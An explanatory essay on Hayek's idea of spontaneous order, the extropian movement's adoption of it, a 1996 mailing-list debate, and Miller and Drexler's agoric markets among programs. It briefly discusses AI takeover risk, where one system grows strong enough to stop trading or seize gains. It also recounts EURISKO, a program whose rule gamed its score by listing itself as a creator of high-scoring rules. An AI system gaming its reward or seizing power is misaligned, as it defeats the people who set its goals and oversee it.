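# Spontaneous order and markets in AI-populated societies, and the critics of the idea

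## What spontaneous order means and how it became an extropian principle

A spontaneous order is an undesigned pattern that arises when many agents follow rules. Languages are the standard example, and markets are the example economists debate. The opposite is a constructed order, which someone arranges for a purpose, as when a founder draws up a firm's organisation chart. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) worked on this distinction for decades and used it to argue against central economic planning.

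In 1988 two graduate students in Los Angeles started a magazine called *Extropy*. The movement that formed around it, the extropians, applied Hayek's idea of spontaneous order to a society he never discussed. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. They expected a future population of enhanced humans, AIs and "uploads" (human minds copied into computers), and most of them thought that property, trade and competition would keep such a society in order with nobody in charge. Some members of the movement and critics outside it disagreed. They feared that the result could be mass poverty, the loss of things people value, a takeover by one system, or a lack of protection for the weak. Both sides reason from what economists know about ordinary human markets.

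### Hayek's two kinds of order

People easily see the order in an army or a firm because they know somebody arranged it. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, an essay first published in the 1960s, Hayek (1981) called this an organisation. (The Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #18* gives his other terms for it, "constructed" or "arranged" order, with the business firm as the example.) Hayek thought that most of the order in a society is spontaneous, meaning that nobody arranged it, and he explained it with examples from physics. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing the molecules one at a time, but can set up conditions in which a crystal will grow. Iron filings near a magnet form a pattern whose general shape anyone can predict, though nobody can predict where each filing will lie. This indirect method produces far more complicated arrangements than anyone could assemble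 by hand, but whoever uses it controls only their general character.

In a society, rules play the role of the magnet. People follow some rules because they face similar circumstances: nearly everyone works for an income and prefers more pay for the same effort. They follow others because they share a culture. Somebody has to enforce the rest, because each person would gain by breaking them even though the whole order depends on general obedience. Hayek was explicit that the pursuit of income will produce some kind of order, but not necessarily a good one, which also requires morals and law. Because enforcing law takes an organisation, a spontaneous order as Hayek described it contains a constructed order, a government that upholds general rules and leaves the details to individuals.

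Spontaneous order requires agents to respond alike in some respects, but they need not be human or know which rules they follow. Iron filings, for example, form a pattern around a magnet without knowing any rules. Hayek traced much of the similarity in how people respond to common surroundings and a common tradition. AIs might share neither with humans, in which case order would have to depend more on enforced rules.

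### What a price conveys

Hayek's main reason for leaving economic decisions dispersed is that the relevant knowledge is dispersed too. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no one person has all the facts about resources, techniques and wants. If someone did, finding the best use of everything would be a problem of pure logic. A committee of well-chosen experts can perhaps master the scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of "time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle, a cargo ship is about to sail half empty, or a warehouse has a surplus that could cover an interruption in supply. Such facts change daily. They also disappear in statistics, because a statistician must lump together items whose differences in location or quality may be decisive.

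So the person on the spot should decide. But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, and needs to know something about it to fit their decisions to everyone else's plans. Hayek argued that prices supply about as much of this information as the person needs.

Hayek's example, with some details added here, is a shortage of tin. A large tin mine floods, and buyers competing for the remaining metal drive up its price. A canning firm that has never heard of the mine sees only that its cans cost more, so it moves some of its fruit into glass jars. Glassmakers then need more sand and fuel, and bid up the price of both. A shopper sees that tinned peaches are more expensive and buys fresh ones. Far away, the owner of a poor deposit that wasn't worth working at the old price starts digging. All of them have saved tin or helped to replace it, and perhaps a handful know why. They would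 have done the same if the cause had been a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause makes no difference to them.

He did not think the adjustments were perfect. The mechanism works worse when prices are rigid, and even flexible prices only get people to "move in the right direction".

This argument has a weaker and a stronger reading, and the difference matters if the planner might be an AI. On the weaker reading, the knowledge exists but is scattered and costs too much to collect. Better sensors and cheaper communication would reduce that problem. On the stronger reading, nobody can hand the knowledge over at all. Econlib's *The Power and Pervasiveness of Spontaneous Order* stresses that much of it is tacit, meaning that people know how to do things they cannot put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* goes further and holds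 that no computer, however powerful, could solve the problem, because the information does not exist until buyers and sellers respond to actual offers. Many people discover what they would pay for something only when they see it selling at that price.

The stronger reading serves the extropians better but is easier to dispute. A system that modelled a buyer closely enough might predict the buyer's response to a price that nobody had offered. Economists have contested the argument from the start. Hayek was replying to Oskar Lange, who defended a "market socialism", and W. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later wrote a direct critique. Even if every step of the argument held, it would address only Hayek's problem of how to serve many people's ends when only they know how much each end matters to them. A powerful system that pursued its own ends and did not care about anyone else's would not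 need to solve that problem.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists have a second, more formal argument for markets. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s, says that a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Economists call such an outcome Pareto optimal, after Vilfredo Pareto. The conditions are secure property, no externalities, no market power and adequate information. (In the full version there must also be a market for everything that people care about.)

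The proof is short for an economy in which people only exchange existing goods. Suppose trading has settled, so everyone has bought the bundle they like best among those they can afford at the going prices. Now suppose some other division of the same goods would make Anna better off and nobody worse off.

- Anna's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it already.
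- Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they had to spend. If it cost less, they could have bought it and used the change to get something more.
- Added together, the new bundles therefore cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth. But they are the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible, and no such improvement exists.

The steps above depend on the conditions. If others can take Anna's goods, prices and ownership no longer determine what she can have. If there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to a trade, her well-being no longer depends only on her own purchases. JoVE's *First Welfare Theorem II* gives the example of a steel factory that dumps waste in a river and harms nearby farmers. The price of steel does not include their loss, so the factory makes too much steel. A seller with market power can hold back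 supply to keep the price up, which prevents some trades that would have benefited both sides. JoVE's example of unequal information is a landlord who hides bad plumbing, so the tenant pays more than the flat is worth.

The theorem implies nothing about distribution. The course text *Introduction to Markets* notes in passing that Pareto optimality "has nothing to say about equity or fairness". An economy in which one owner holds nearly everything and everyone else barely survives can be Pareto optimal, because helping the others would make the owner worse off.

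People also misread the theorem in the opposite direction. Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) complains that economists often conclude that real markets must fail because they do not meet the theorem's conditions. That doesn't follow, because the conditions are enough to guarantee efficiency, but a market that misses some of them may still do well, or at least better than the available alternatives. Hayek would have gone further, since he thought that assuming nearly perfect knowledge had led economists to judge prices by the wrong standard. His argument starts from ignorance and does not need the theorem. A critic who shows that a condition fails has removed the guarantee of efficiency, but still has to show that some other arrangement would do better.

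The later disputes about AI societies are largely about whether these conditions would hold among advanced AIs. Much stronger agents might not leave human property alone, and one system might grow powerful enough to dictate terms and no longer need to trade. Buyers may be unable to tell what an AI seller knows or intends. Some harms, such as the release of a dangerous technology, fall on everyone and aren't reflected in prices. The poverty objection can hold even if every condition is met.

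### From a magazine to a set of principles

Max O'Connor and Tom W. Bell founded the magazine *Extropy*, taking its title from a word for the opposite of entropy. O'Connor, who had come from Oxford to the University of Southern California to study philosophy, renamed himself Max More to express his aim of always improving. Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. Hughes (2002) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the first issue named libertarian politics as one of the topics the magazine would promote. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Most of the movement existed on the list, since most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one. In 1991 the magazine devoted an issue to emergent order, with an essay by Morrow on privately produced law and More's "Order Without Orderers".

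The Observer (1995) named Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand among the movement's sources, along with Nietzsche, comic books and chaos theory. *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist political thought, describes a division among extropians over the state. Some were minarchists, who wanted to keep a state with minimal monetary and policing functions. Most were anarcho-capitalists, who wanted private firms to supply even police, defence and money.

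By the early 1990s More had reduced the movement's outlook to five Extropian Principles, the fifth of which was "Spontaneous Order". In version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) granted that spontaneous and imposed orders both "have their place" but thought that people undervalued the spontaneous kind. He saw it in evolution, ecosystems and brains, and in agoric systems, where programs own computing resources and trade services with one another. His argument for markets, recognisably Hayek's, was that price signals "embody more information than any person or organization could ever gather".

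More's politics went well beyond Hayek's. He listed democracy alongside tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as something society was evolving away from, towards "a polycentric system of distributed power". Hayek had also used "polycentric", as a synonym for spontaneous, but he kept the organisation that enforces the rules.

In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced the principle of spontaneous order with two others, "Open Society" and "Self-Direction". The text is dated 1998, but Hughes puts the change in 2000 and connects it with outside criticism, a growing number of non-libertarians on the mailing lists and More's own development. (In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for a wider range of politics.) In the new version, More favoured the rule of law and said he was not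 attached to any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. He also accepted hierarchical and bureaucratic institutions, as long as individuals were free to leave them. The new reading list omits Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea* and includes Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, but it keeps David Friedman's anarcho-capitalist *The Machinery of Freedom*.

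In 1996 More wrote that no group of experts could understand and control the complexity of an economy and society. In 1998 he specified a society "composed of other individuals like themselves". This qualifier matters for AI because the claim no longer covers a controller far more intelligent than everyone under it, whether or not More had such a controller in mind. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, kept the two new principles in version 3.11 and added a phrase against "unnecessary hierarchy".

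The membership seems to have changed less than the text. In a poll of list participants in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15% held other alternative views that generally favoured a minimal state. The figures come from Hughes, who criticised the movement from the democratic left. They cover only those who chose to answer, but they match his impression of the discussion on the lists.

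Hughes reports that More himself, in a commentary on version 3.0 of the Principles, argued that extropianism was not "libertarian" and could fit several kinds of open society. In *Group Hug*, a June 2004 message to the mailing list, More (2004) announced an interview that would clarify which political views fitted the Principles. The Extropy Institute (2004) featured that interview, by the writer R. U. Sirius, in its July newsletter. According to the Institute's official answer on politics, quoted in the same message, extropians generally preferred markets to central control but could differ over how much government should do. Some might want public money for basic research, and others a state that did little beyond keeping the legal order of the market. Still others wished to try "polycentric law", under which competing bodies supply the law. Socialism, fascism and theocracy were still excluded.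 The Institute no longer asked for agreement on the role of the state, but the preference for markets had survived every revision.

### Uploads, superintelligence and the Singularity

For the extropians, uploading was mainly a way to avoid dying. In 1996 More listed it among the ways to conquer death and described it as moving a personality from a biological body into "superior embodiments". Uploading was also one route to becoming posthuman, which to him meant a person of unprecedented physical and mental capacity, able to reprogram themselves and potentially immortal. He expected humans to evolve together with their intelligent machines and eventually merge with them. In that case, many of the superintelligent traders of the future would be people or former people, which probably helps explain why extropians worried less than their critics about how humans would fare among them. Not everyone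 in the circle expected such continuity. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the Institute's first conference, in 1994, and argued that robots would inevitably supersede humans.

Machine intelligence was part of the outlook from early on. Hughes quotes a 1990 essay in which More named "artificial ultraintelligence" among the technologies that would transform human life, along with life extension and space habitation. Bell and Taillandier distinguish two routes to superintelligence in later transhumanist writing: simulating human minds on computers, which Moravec made famous, and engineering an AI directly. The difference matters for a market society because an upload would start with human motives and a human upbringing, and so with much of the common tradition on which Hayek's order relies, while an engineered AI need have none of it. Both would be software that their owners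 could copy.

Some extropians expected these technologies to bring on a Singularity, a period of change so fast and radical that nobody can foresee life beyond it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had proposed the idea in a 1993 essay about the arrival of self-willed AI. More mentioned it in 1996 as the view of "some of us", and left both the Singularity and uploading out of the text of version 3.0. The expectation was still common on the list. In the 2002 poll, only 21% of respondents thought that no single breakthrough would reshape humanity's future, and respondents' average date for the next one was 2017.

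## Max More's argument for order without a designer

The extropians' fullest case for spontaneous order is an essay in the seventh issue of their magazine. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, argued that transhumanists should accept spontaneous order as a constraint on how they pursue their goals. They might want to remake human beings, but they should not try to plan the result for everyone. (The essay survives online as a blog's repost. The blog's copy of another article from that issue differs from a 1991 reprint, so the wording may not be exactly More's.) More didn't set out numbered premises, but his argument comes to roughly this:

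1. Complex order can arise without a designer when many elements follow suitable rules.
2. A designed order can be only as complex as its designers can understand and control. An undesigned order has no such ceiling.
3. No planner could gather and use all the scattered knowledge that an economy depends on, however powerful the planner's computers.
4. Market prices put this knowledge to use, provided that people respect one another's property.
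5. A society therefore does better if it leaves its overall pattern to the market than if experts direct it.
6. Changing human nature poses the same kind of problem. People who try many different paths will make discoveries that a single plan would miss, and a free society rewards them for sharing what they find.
7. So individuals should decide for themselves how to change their bodies, minds and children, as long as they leave others free to do the same.

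More wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. He also wanted constitutional protection for self-modification. He expected people who disagreed about how to live to settle in separate space habitats.

### What the examples support

More took his examples from many fields. Evolution produced organisms that nobody designed. In the Game of Life, a computer model in which each cell of a grid switches on or off according to its neighbours, a few simple rules generate moving patterns that the rules do not specify. Artificial neural networks learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, and the brain works without a central processor. He expected builders of AI to coordinate many small programs by similar means, including the market-like methods of agoric systems.

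He also used Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or cheat each other. A very simple program called Tit-for-Tat did best. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move, so it never cheats first and resumes cooperating as soon as its partner does. When Axelrod let successful programs multiply, Tit-for-Tat spread through the population.

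These examples are good evidence for premise 1, but they give little support to premise 5, which requires the resulting order to be good for those who live in it. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, including parasites. A neural network organises itself around feedback that its trainer chose, and Axelrod decided how many points each move would earn. Of More's main examples, only the market ties success to what the participants want, and even there the wants of people with more money count for more. The case for premise 5 therefore rests on Hayek's argument about knowledge and prices (premises 3 and 4).

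Premise 6 seems to me the weakest step. A canning firm that misjudges the tin market finds out within weeks and can change course, but someone who has altered their own motives may no longer want to change back. A dangerous technology can also hurt people who never agreed to the experiment. More answered that property rights should make people bear the costs they impose on others. He applied this to population growth, where he wanted those who create children to answer for the social costs. This approach can work when a court can trace the damage and the culprit can pay for it, but it is much less useful against a harm too large for anyone to compensate.

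### The limits More set

More accepted a role for designed orders, as he did in his later Principles. A writer, for example, has to organize a paper deliberately. But More thought societies as a whole should order themselves spontaneously while containing many smaller designed orders.

More also thought that a market depends on rules. The basic rule is self-ownership, the right to live and think as one chooses while respecting the same right in others, and he treated all other property rights as extensions of it. Those who steal, assault or defraud should compensate their victims. Both law and culture have to uphold these rules. A market can survive many violations, but he expected chaos if they became too common or affected something as central as the monetary system.

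More's position is narrower than its title suggests. The market outcome has no designer, but someone must define and enforce the property rights, and More declined to discuss whether that requires a state. He offered two reasons to think people might keep the rules: a calculation about long lives, and his co-editor's article on private law.

### Why longer lives might make cooperation pay

The calculation uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. More gave no figures, so this example uses the usual ones. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

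In a single round, cheating earns you more than cooperating, whatever your partner does. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* that you and your partner will meet again, and that your partner plays Tit-for-Tat. Constant cooperation earns you 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Constant cheating earns 5 points once and 1 point a round after that, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cheating every other round earns 5 and 0 in turn, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *p*²).

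| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Always cooperate | Always cheat | Cheat every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 300 | 104 | 251.3 |

Cooperation is at least as good as either kind of cheating once *p* reaches two thirds, which means an average of three rounds. Axelrod called lengthening the expected relationship "enlarging the shadow of the future", and More thought that conquering ageing would lengthen it greatly. People who expected to live for centuries would have to live with the consequences of a fraud for just as long. Computer records would let communities identify cheats who arrived from elsewhere, and boycotts would become a serious punishment.

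The arithmetic is right, but it shows less than More wanted. Against a partner who always cheats, your best reply is to cheat too, however long the game lasts. Mutual cheating is therefore as stable as mutual cooperation, and long life makes cooperation possible but not certain. The result also depends on the partner being able to retaliate. In the 90% row, cooperation is worth 30 points, so a player who could seize 31 points at once and leave the partner unable to respond would gain by doing so. Reputation also restrains only those who can't easily acquire a new identity, and software may be able to.

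### Bell's privately produced law

In *Privately Produced Law*, published in the same issue under his own name, Bell (1991) argued that law does not need a state. He thought a government could hire private soldiers and police and still be a state, as long as it kept control of the law. He wanted polycentric law, produced by competing private bodies.

Suppose a customer cheats you and refuses to go to court. Your legal insurer compensates you, takes over your claim, and arranges with the customer's insurer for a hearing before a private court. If the customer loses, their premiums soar or they lose their cover, and a credit bureau run by the insurers warns other companies. Few people would deal with someone who had no insurance. Your insurer could pursue an uninsured offender itself or sell the claim to a private police agency or bounty hunter, who would collect from the offender's wages.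 As a last resort, the offender would go to a workhouse until the debt was paid.

Customer demand would determine the content of the law. Both parties have to agree on a court, so Bell expected the courts to converge on a basic code against aggression. His economic reason came from David Friedman, who thought people will pay more to be left alone than others will pay to push them around. Hal was less sure, and pointed out in a 1997 message to the mailing list that private law could make a victimless act prohibitively expensive if a religious majority felt strongly enough about it.

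Bell's main historical example is Anglo-Saxon England. Groups of ten to twelve people vouched for one another's behaviour and paid the fines of any member who broke the law, which gave each group a reason to watch its members and expel the worst. Few people would deal with anyone who didn't belong to a group. Courts of neighbours heard cases, and a killer owed compensation to the victim's family.

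Royal law eventually replaced this system, and Bell's account of how that happened is awkward for his own case. Weak victims could not always get strong offenders into court, so kings helped them in return for a surcharge paid by the offender, which made enforcement profitable. The threat of invasion concentrated power in the king's hands, and in the ninth century King Alfred declared that anyone guilty of assault owed him money for breaking his peace. Later kings used taxes to undercut rival courts, and they also had more force. When Henry II and Archbishop Thomas Becket disagreed about the boundary between royal and church law, Bell writes, Henry "had Becket killed".

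Yet Bell thought that a future tyrant would probably fail, because war is expensive and an agency without taxes would have to charge its customers more or serve them worse to pay for it. A would-be dictator would also find no capital to seize and would face many protection agencies at once. This argument is reasonable when the agencies are of similar strength and act against the aggressor, but less reassuring if one is much stronger or several collude. Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for *Extropy*, thought the chief danger was collusion leading to war and tyranny. His compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* was to let private firms choose, judge and enforce the law, while a central government enforced anti-trust rules against them.

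Bell also reported William Landes and Richard Posner's argument that private courts depend on state courts to back up their decisions, set too few precedents and leave a confusing mix of jurisdictions. He thought Bruce Benson had answered them with cases such as the law merchant, a body of commercial law that medieval traders developed. Bell added that business was moving to private arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association received 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980, and Bell (1999) put the figure for 1995 at 62,423. The growth shows that many firms prefer a private judge. But American courts will enforce an arbitrator's award, so these figures aren't evidence of how arbitration would work without a state behind it.

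### The 1996 exchange

In July 1996 More posted version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles to the mailing list, and an argument over the fifth principle, "Spontaneous Order", ran well into August. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at the University of Western Australia, started it with *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996). He sympathised with most of extropian philosophy but couldn't see why it should lead to libertarianism. He wrote that the state had also emerged without an outside designer, and that free markets "don't seem to stay 'free'" because they drift towards domination by one or a few firms, with Microsoft as his example. He published a longer critique of the movement in 2000.

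Two days later Goertzel added a more basic objection. He agreed that governments are bad at fixing prices, but he compared the economy to a set of nonlinear equations, which can have several solutions. The market finds one solution, with no guarantee that it is the best. He likened those who assume it is the best to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed he lived in the best of all possible worlds. In another message Goertzel asked for a definition of "good" that did not depend on what tends to last, since a bad social system can be as persistent as a delusion.

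More replied that he had never called market results the best, only better than those of "any other known system", and asked what Goertzel would put in place of markets. He also said he saw no way to determine what a good result is except through the free choices of individuals contracting with one another. John K. Clark, another member of the list, made a similar case. He granted that small accidents can lock a market into a poor standard, such as the QWERTY keyboard, but doubted that politicians would choose standards any better.

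I think More's reply to the Pangloss charge succeeds, because an imperfect system can still be the best one available. But if free contracts are the only test of a good result, as he claims, then markets beat the alternatives by definition, and his comparison with other known systems provides no evidence for them. He needed a standard that a market could fail to meet, such as health or income, as Goertzel had asked for.

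Goertzel's point about multiple solutions is also valid, though its importance depends on the case. Where the conditions of the first welfare theorem hold, every solution the market can reach is Pareto optimal, so no other outcome would be better for everyone. The conditions fail for keyboards and software because each new user of a standard makes it more useful to the others, which is an externality. A market can then settle on one standard even if everyone would prefer to switch together to another.

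On monopoly, More answered that Netscape, Sun and others were keeping pressure on Microsoft, and asked whether government committees would run the software market better. Later events partly supported both sides. American courts found that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly, partly in its campaign against Netscape, but much of its dominance faded as computing moved to the web and to phones. Goertzel had imagined a social "immune system", rather than government committees, to keep any organisation from growing too large. Clark objected that such a mechanism would have to be more powerful than Microsoft from the start, and that the same positive feedback could then make it grow. Goertzel had no design that met this objection, which also applies to any private agency strong enough to enforce property rights on everyone else.

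The objection about the state led to a dispute over definitions. Tim Freeman (1996) answered that spontaneous order is likely to be good only where things repeatedly reorganise and compete, and that states last too long for that and few citizens seriously consider moving to another one. More instead wrote that governments might result from a kind of spontaneous order but are not examples of it. A market runs on property rights and prices, and he could see no comparable rules behind the brutality, accidents and false beliefs that had produced powerful governments.

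Sarah Marr (1996) asked whether More was defining "spontaneous order" by what extropians found desirable. More denied it and said that some spontaneous orders might be bad by extropian standards. When Marr pressed him, More gave the corporation as an example of something designed that a spontaneous order produces. Marr replied that people structure corporations deliberately, which is a separate process of design, and More accepted that they did not really disagree. Peter McCluskey (1996) objected to the restriction in More's definition, arguing that trial and error is essential to many spontaneous orders, that ants can organise a colony with false beliefs or none, and that nobody can state simple rules for the evolution of wings. He also suggested that the FDA, which More wanted to abolish, might be a spontaneous result of politicians reacting to headlines about drug deaths.

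I think McCluskey was right, and More's denial doesn't remove the difficulty. If spontaneous orders can be good or bad, calling the market spontaneous is no argument for it. The argument has to come from particular features of markets, such as consent and the information in prices. More also conceded that a spontaneous process can produce something that destroys spontaneous order. Bell's history of royal law looks like an example, and neither man explained convincingly what would stop it from happening again.

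Freeman's answer is the most useful reply because it gives a testable condition, but it creates a problem for another part of More's essay. More wanted very long lives because they encourage cooperation, while Freeman thought that order improves through turnover. A society of immortal owners might have little turnover, even with plenty of cooperation.

On 19 August More announced that he would drop the principle of Spontaneous Order. He had been considering this for over a year, and the discussion had encouraged further thought. He wrote that most people found the idea hard to understand and that it might suggest extropians liked "*all* spontaneous orders and their products". He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership". Version 3.0 used other names, but the plan suggests that he had come to see the rule about ownership as the part worth defending.

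### More recent versions

The recent work closest to More's view is probably Foresight Institute's *4. SKIM THE MANUAL*, a chapter of a book on voluntary cooperation. It proposes that players of any level of intelligence could keep voluntary cooperation as a common goal over many rounds of future games, and so reach worlds that are better for each by their own standards. The chapter shares More's emphasis on consent and repeated dealings, but it also shares the problem that a player could be strong enough to end the game.

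The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) uses Hayek's argument about knowledge, as More did, and says that markets and technology together drive growth. But More's essay was mainly about people's right to experiment on themselves, while Andreessen mainly wants technology to advance faster, and he argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He is also friendlier to the state. More thought that society was evolving away from democracy, whereas Andreessen wants the United States and its allies to be strong, including militarily.

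Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". In its early statements, the movement appealed to thermodynamics as well as economics, arguing that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this happen. It expressed no particular loyalty to biological life, whereas More hoped that humans would merge with their machines and judged institutions by what they did for individuals. The e/acc argument moves directly from what physics tends to produce to what people ought to want. Goertzel objected to that inference in 1996, though More could answer that he had never made it.

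## Markets among programs

Agoric systems, which More listed among his examples of spontaneous order, began as a proposal for software. In 1988 Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, an MIT researcher known for his writing on nanotechnology, published three papers about programs that own resources and trade with one another. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. An operating system usually shares out a computer's time and memory by fixed rules, which Miller and Drexler compared to central planning. Applying Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, they thought such rules would become grossly inefficient on large networks, because thousands of programmers would each know only part of what the tasks were worth.

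### Property inside a computer

The design in *Markets and Computation* starts with encapsulation, a programming practice that stops one program from reading or altering the contents of another. Programmers adopted it because large programs kept failing when one part changed data that another part relied on. Miller and Drexler saw that it does what Hayek wanted property law to do, and in their view computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights". Encapsulation gives each program a protected space, so its author can predict what will happen there without knowing what the rest of the system is doing.

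Contact between programs needs permission too. Program A can reach program B only if A created B, if A's creator had access to B and gave A that access at the start, or if another program with access to B passes it to A. Programmers call this capability security. For example, a program that has never received access to a payroll system cannot even send it a request.

Miller and Drexler then extended ownership to processor time and memory. Some operating systems give every running process an equal turn, so a program can get more processor time by splitting into more processes, which leaves less for other programs. If somebody owns the processor and charges for it, the extra processes cost money. A program passes its costs on to its customers, perhaps with a royalty for its author, and the human user ultimately pays for everything. On a personal computer, the user also owns the machine, so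 most of the money returns to the user and serves only for accounting.

Prices can guide choices that a fixed rule handles badly. For example, a program can store an answer or recompute it for each request. Storing it is cheaper if the rent for the space is less than the cost of recomputing the answer for every request. With ten requests an hour and a recomputing cost of half a cent, the program should pay up to 5 cents an hour for the space. If memory becomes scarce, its price rises and programs across the system discard the answers least worth keeping. Royalties also influence what people write, because code that saves other programs money can earn some of that money for its author.

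The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well, and answered that negotiating every small transaction costs too much. Miller and Drexler expected that, for the same reason, small pieces of software would group into "firms" that run by command on the inside and trade only with outsiders.

### Auctions for time and rent for memory

In *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller described algorithms for starting such a market. They called the algorithms scaffolding and expected better ones to replace them.

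Processor time poses an odd problem. A program has to be running to raise its bid, but it has to win the auction before it can run. Drexler and Miller's solution was a bid that rises by itself. The program chooses a starting bid and a rate of increase, and after it has waited for a time *t* its bid is:

starting bid + rate × *t*

The program that bids highest gets the next slice of processor time but pays only the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, a program gains little by guessing what others will offer, and the sensible bid is what the time is worth to it.

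If the going price is 10 cents a slice, a program whose bid starts at zero and rises by 2 cents a slice will win about one slice in five. A program with an urgent task can choose a faster rate, and will usually pay more. A program whose task is worth only 3 cents can enter a fixed bid and run if the price ever falls that low. The auctioneer caps starting bids so that newcomers cannot keep jumping ahead of a program that has waited a long time on the fastest rate. Any program that uses that rate and can pay will eventually run.

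A landlord rents out memory by ranking requests by the price offered per unit and granting them from the highest down until one does not fit. The price per unit in that rejected request becomes the rent for every tenant. Tenants pay in advance, and the landlord evicts any that cannot pay.

Eviction takes the place of garbage collection, the routine that clears out data nobody uses any more. It also removes abandoned programs that ordinary methods have trouble detecting. If three such programs on three companies' computers refer to one another in a loop, each appears to be in use, and the companies may not trust each other enough to move all three to one machine and check. Under the rent system, the programs can only pass the same money around while their landlords keep taking some of it, so they soon run out of money and are evicted.

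Some programs are worth keeping even though they are rarely used. Drexler and Miller's example is a program that holds a plan for coping with an asteroid impact. The programs that might need it could pay retainers to cover its rent, but each does better if the others pay. To get around this, the asteroid program would add a surcharge whenever someone used it and share the proceeds among those that had paid retainers, in proportion to what each had paid, which would make the retainer an investment.

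This arrangement depends on honest accounts. Drexler and Miller pointed out that a program could gain by embezzling the dividends, or by quoting falsely low costs to attract customers. Their simplest remedy was to have programs share standard accounting modules that could recognise and trust one another. They also granted that their methods use far more computation than ordinary garbage collection, and so suit only large programs.

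### A payment through three programs

In a hypothetical example, a user pays 10 cents for a summary of a foreign newspaper article. The summarising program pays a translation program, which pays a dictionary program to look up rare words.

| Program | Receives (cents) | Pays for processor time | Pays the next program | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Translator | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
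| Dictionary | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Of the user's 10 cents, 6 go to the owners of processors. The programs keep the other 4 to cover memory rent and royalties. The dictionary handles 30 requests an hour, which leaves it with 30 cents. It pays 20 in memory rent and sends 10 to its author as royalties.

Then somebody writes a dictionary that finds the same words with 1 cent of processor time and charges 2 cents. The translator switches to it and saves a cent on each request. The old dictionary could match the new price, but 2 cents would only cover its processor time and leave nothing for rent. If it has 60 cents saved, it can pay rent for three more hours whether it cuts its price or not, and then the landlord will evict it. The new dictionary makes 30 cents an hour after processor costs and can afford the same rent. If several translators are competing for work, the saving should eventually reach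 the user.

Nobody had to inspect both dictionaries and decide which to delete, but the translator did have to check that the cheaper answers were correct. If the newcomer had saved processor time by guessing and the translator had not detected it, the older dictionary would still have gone broke, even though it was better.

### Why there might be fewer predators

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, asked what behaviour would spread among programs in such a market. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning ways of behaving that rivals cannot displace once most of a population has adopted them. Their comparison of nature, human markets and the "direct" markets they proposed comes to this:

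| | Biological ecosystems | Human markets | Direct markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplies | Genes | Firms and business ideas | Programs |
| Where new versions come from | Mutation | Inventors and entrepreneurs | Programmers, and programs that write programs |
| Measure of success | Population, biomass and energy | Net worth | Net worth |
| Basic rules | Physics and genetics | Property law, which punishes theft afterwards | Encapsulation, which prevents theft |
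| Strategy that lasts | Attack and defence | Produce, and be wary | Produce, and be wary |

The new market is "direct" because the programs that get copied also receive the money, so a successful program could spend its earnings on running more copies of itself. A good management technique makes its user rich, but the technique itself cannot use that money to spread to more people.

Predators and prey have opposite interests, so both put a great deal into attack and defence. Miller and Drexler saw a similar waste in forests, where trees build huge trunks to get above their neighbours, although a low carpet of plants could catch the light without trunks. Buyers and sellers, by contrast, both want the transaction to happen. If theft is impossible, a program can get something from another only by offering something in return. Cheating is still possible, but customers that check what they buy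 will drive out sellers that cheat. So the strategy that lasts is to deliver real value and be wary of others.

Miller and Drexler cite EURISKO as an example of what goes wrong without firm rules. The program, written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, evolved its own rules of thumb and gave more processing time to those with a high score for "interestingness". One rule reached the maximum score just by adding its name to the list of creators of other high-scoring rules. Miller and Drexler would have replaced the score with a currency that no program could create. A ring of programs that reward only each other would then go broke, like the three abandoned programs above.

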